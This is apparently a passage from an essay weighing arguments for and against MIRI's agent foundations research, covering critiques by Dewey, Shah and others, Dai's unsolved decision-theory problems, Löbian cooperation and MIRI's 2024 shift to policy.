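Few supporters make the case for prediction. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who did, although some critics seem to have had it in mind. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, is working towards a predictive theory and expects to succeed. Kosoy considers this too ambitious. In the discussion of *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), the forum post that became Rice and Manheim's paper, she cited Rice's theorem, a computer science result named after a different Rice. The theorem implies that no general procedure can settle an interesting question about the behaviour of every possible program. Wentworth compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle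 calculate a gas's behaviour from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. His aim may survive Kosoy's objection, because a theory that gives rough answers about typical systems doesn't have to answer every question about every program.

Bensinger thought deconfusion and specification were both roughly accurate descriptions of the aim. He also expected mathematics to improve informal descriptions of reasoning, partly by showing that people had been using the wrong concepts. Demski expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that success in AI would require enough mastery of rationality to "build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands".

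### Can the theory reach real systems?

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, agreed with MIRI that AIXI and CDT are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, but he doubted that better accounts would help anyone build an AI system. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped people predict, explain or fix a fault in it. His main precedent was AIXI, which is about as complete and principled as a theory can be. He could find no application of it to real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work.

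Dewey thought that if agent foundations reached maturity and people did little other safety research, there was about a 20 per cent chance that it would significantly help them build safe advanced AI. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

He also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. He didn't treat philosophers in the same way, believing that MIRI had significantly advanced philosophical decision theory even though few of them had taken up its ideas. He blamed social and communication problems in philosophy, partly because the few philosophers he knew to have studied the work seriously had persuaded him of its quality. He could point to no similar group of AI researchers. Those who reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy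 mostly seemed to understand them, but their reviews still suggested that the work would do little to reduce the risks.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objects to the number of steps between the theory and its use. Agent foundations would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to produce safe advanced AI. He thinks an imprecise theory can support one such step but not two, and he expects MIRI's theories always to be imprecise. In the discussion under Bensinger's 2018 comment on decision theory, he said that UDT and logical induction had little to do with understanding the game-playing systems AlphaGo and OpenAI Five. He expected, with less confidence, that the same would be true of the first powerful AI systems.

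Daniel Filan replied that classical decision theory, game theory and probability theory had contributed a great deal to how people learned to build such game-playing systems. He thought the relevant question was whether work on embedded agency could become as successful as those theories, and then as influential.

Probability theory is a good answer to the charge that abstract theory never reaches engineers, because probability and expected reward appear directly in the methods they use to train AI systems. Dewey's precedent, by contrast, is an ideal that nobody can run. But probability theory is more than three centuries old. Filan expected the new theory to have its effect sooner after succeeding. Shah replied that he would still be surprised if it influenced the first powerful systems, should those arrive soon. They could both be right about decision theory and still disagree about whether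 to work on it.

Shah also asked when the research would make a difference. If nobody can build powerful AI without agent foundations, postponing the research does little harm. The research matters most if people can build powerful AI without it and the result is a catastrophe. Shah hoped that the first powerful systems would be only slightly more capable than people, that ordinary machine learning methods could make them safe, and that they could then help to finish the theory.

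Manheim had his own doubts about the idea of levels, although it later appeared in the paper he co-wrote. He pointed out that replacing an exact model of a system with a more abstract one always loses some accuracy. He thought a precise theory was better because its users can work out how much accuracy they lose. Economists know that their model of rational people is wrong, but they can begin to measure the error. They can do much less with behavioural theories whose errors nobody can quantify.

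### Rockets and steam engines

Yudkowsky has compared building advanced AI without understanding agency to building a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus or orbital mechanics. Rice and Manheim cite this comparison as part of the case for deconfusion.

If a failure leaves no chance to try again, people can learn very little from trial and error, and a theory that predicts how a system will behave before it is run is very valuable. Dewey agreed that some advanced AI systems would reach a point after which people could no longer intervene.

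The comparison is weaker in what it suggests about the theory. At 11 kilometres per second, about the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth, Newton's mechanics ignores relativistic effects whose relative size is roughly

$$\frac{v^2}{c^2} \approx \left(\frac{11}{300{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one part in a billion. Engineers can therefore use a theory they know to be false, because they can calculate how little the error matters. Nobody can do this for a trained neural network and a logical inductor. We don't know how far apart they are, or which of the inductor's guarantees would survive the difference.

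Steam engines are an awkward precedent for Yudkowsky, because engineers had been building them for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, that a heat engine's efficiency has a limit that depends only on its hottest and coldest temperatures. For steam at 373 kelvins and surroundings at 293, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. A participant in the discussion with Shah suggested that MIRI might think of an ideal reasoner as like Carnot's ideal engine. Shah wasn't sure that such a reasoner exists. Even if it does, he doubted that people would find it, understand it and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrived by other means.

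Developers have since produced very capable AI systems by training them, without a theory of agency, much as engineers built steam engines without Carnot's theory. So the theory did not have to come first for the machines to work, and Bensinger had already allowed that trial and error could produce a system that reasons well. Yudkowsky's comparison is about whether the rocket reaches its target, and a powerful engine is no evidence that it will. But early steam boilers often exploded, and engineers learned from the explosions. Which comparison fits better therefore depends mostly on whether people will be able to learn from the first serious failures of advanced AI, which no result about Newcomb's problem can establish.

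### Is rationality more like momentum or fitness?

In September 2018, Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to a mindset he thought was common in the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. In his original version, given on the page *Something like realism about rationality* on Rice's wiki, reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like reproductive fitness. Momentum is an exact quantity that obeys the same laws in a planet and a billiard ball. Fitness, roughly an organism's tendency to leave offspring, is a useful idea, but it depends on the environment, and no biologist can calculate a beaver's fitness from a short equation. Ngo said his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to his doubts about this mindset.

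Demski replied that he and MIRI were closer to thinking of rationality as being like fitness, and that not much depended on the difference. Evolutionary biologists consider fitness very important without worrying much about how real it is. Demski worked on the subject because he was confused about it, and work on AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while he remained confused.

A sceptic accepted the comparison with biology but used it to argue against the research. However interesting fitness may be, the sceptic argued, someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should give one to an animal and see what happens. This is a better objection than the one about realism because it doesn't depend on what rationality is. Studying rationality may not be the quickest way to make AI safe, and Demski's confusion doesn't show that it is.

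Demski answers with a comparison to computer security. A model that usually predicts what attackers will do is not enough to make a system secure, so the system's designers want an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Demski wants the same kind of argument for AI systems, because watching what a system does in many tests only supports a model that is usually right. He explains why observation may be insufficient, but he doesn't show that agent foundations can supply the argument.

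In 2020 Ngo was still keen on deconfusion but wanted researchers to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. He later wrote that his position on realism had changed dramatically and that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment. He has come much closer to believing in a general theory of agency, but he recommends evidence from firms and states more than from dilemmas about predictors.

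### What the research has settled

The case for incidental utility needs only some useful results. Logical induction is one, and Rice and Manheim also mention Löbian cooperation, in which Löb's theorem leads to a better result than it did when Emmy took the $5. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Let *P* be the sentence "both programs cooperate".

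1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Then, if they search for long enough, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true.
3. The programs' axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem *P* is provable without the supposition.
4. Both programs find proofs and cooperate.

The programs don't have to be copies, and neither has to simulate the other. Either one would still defect against a program that always defects, because it would find no proof that its opponent would cooperate. This is an advance in game theory, but its value for AI safety is less clear, because nobody can read a large neural network's weights and prove much about what it will do.

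The research may have incidental uses, but Dai has argued that it could also do harm by speeding up AI capabilities. He gave this as one reason he stopped working on decision theory.

Deconfusion is harder to judge. In 2023 Dai listed seven major problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would, before he mostly moved on to studying how philosophy makes progress. As far as he knew, none had a definitive solution, and he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. For example, UDT assumes that an agent can examine its own source code to work out which other agents will choose as it does, and people can't do this. UDT also leaves out values that refer to oneself, such as wanting this copy of me to survive, although people seem to have them.

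Another of Dai's problems threatens the claim that agents do better by following UDT. Suppose a large population plays the twin prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, with the two Emmys' payoffs. Most players follow UDT, a share *c* follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. If the followers of UDT cooperate and the followers of CDT defect, their average winnings are

$$\text{UDT: } 3(1-c) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } 4(1-c) + c = 4 - 3c$$

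Followers of CDT always get a dollar more than followers of UDT. With *c* at 10 per cent, they average $3.70 and followers of UDT average $2.70. UDT still recommends cooperating, because if all its followers defected, everyone would get $1. But a follower of CDT in this population has no selfish reason to switch to UDT.

One commenter thought this was no more serious than the fact that cheats do well when everyone else believes cheating is impossible. Kosoy went further and argued that no theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Any sensible driver will swerve for a rock. But if two drivers follow the same theory, they must share the risk or take turns, so each does worse than the rock. Dai answered that a rock has no decision theory, so it doesn't raise the same puzzle as a CDT agent who sees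 no reason to change. Kosoy believed that her own mathematical theory of learning agents had made progress on several of the problems Dai raised, though she found and corrected mistakes in her argument while explaining it. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

So by Dai's account, UDT has made decision theory more puzzling. Discovering that a subject is harder than it looked is a kind of progress, and philosophers might value it for its own sake. But it doesn't amount to deconfusion as Rice and Manheim describe it, because their examples are subjects such as infinity and electromagnetism, where people started out confused and ended up with a theory that could answer their questions.

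Shah credits MIRI with clearing up one confusion that matters for safety, the belief that people could always unplug a dangerous AI system. He raised no objection about levels here, because the point applies directly to advanced AI. MIRI's example needed no formal decision theory. There is even less evidence for the cases for precise specification and prediction, since nobody has built an advanced AI system from a theory of embedded agency or used such a theory to predict an arbitrary system.

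### MIRI changes course

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it turned to new, more engineering-heavy projects from 2017 to 2020. Soares wrote in December 2020 that a research push had "largely failed", but he meant the one that began in 2017, not the work on decision theory. MIRI continued to support both programmes on a smaller scale.

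By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time unless governments first slowed AI down. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers expected AGI within ten years. MIRI (2024) describes its new aim as informing policymakers and the public and trying to mobilise a response. The agent foundations team left in summer 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of the change in priorities, and that he had been out of a job for over a month without yet securing funding.

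MIRI's leaders came to share the critics' worry about timing, but not their hope that other methods would work. Yudkowsky and Soares now think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, and should first look for ways to enhance human intelligence. One staff member disagreed in a note to the strategy update, and thought that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

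In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a possible donor asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded and whether their goals were valuable. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. Such influence would satisfy the case for incidental utility, but the other three cases require more.

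In the same discussion, a critic complained that MIRI's arguments had hardly changed even though deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had produced AI systems very different from those Yudkowsky once imagined. The critic thought modern systems might pick up human values and ways of thinking because they learn from human writing. The employee replied that the type of system had never been central to the argument. In the employee's view, it is very hard to give any sufficiently powerful system the right goals, and training makes this harder because people understand trained systems less well than ones they design by hand.

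That reply supports MIRI's view of the danger better than it supports agent foundations as a remedy. If engineers designed AI systems by hand, they could build a precise theory of agency directly into the design. When they train neural networks, someone also has to show how the theory applies to a network, and Shah doubts this step.

### Who continues

Garrabrant, Demski and the rest of the team planned to continue as independent researchers, and Demski co-wrote *Understanding Trust* in 2025. The research group Dovetail also works on the mathematics of AI agents. Its mission, as quoted in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, is to help people get through the creation of powerful AI by explaining the nature of such agents.

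It is hard to establish how much money supports this work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was meant to help funders see what had already received money, but this proved difficult, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* doesn't collect public funding figures. The later review has about 800 links, up from about 300 a year earlier, partly because its compilers searched harder and partly because AI safety as a whole has grown. The increase doesn't show whether agent foundations has grown too.

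Some people find the work easier to justify if they have given up on the alternatives. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* says its comparison isn't a criticism. It predicts that without regulation, practical safety techniques will only contribute to bad outcomes. It therefore considers theoretical work a sensible choice, but says regulation should come first.

Researchers still disagree about whether the subject should be tested by experiment. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) found it hard to think how an experiment could be relevant to his work. A critic replied in a comment that experiments are how people find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. The critic granted that some abstract theories had succeeded, but only after scientists tested the early versions and repaired or abandoned them.

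One theorist offered an example of how the research might connect to real systems. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, and there is some evidence that this approximates Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by their length that AIXI uses to make predictions. If this holds up, Dewey's main precedent for a theory without applications will turn out to have an application. The theorist admitted that the connection was very loose and was working on a better example.
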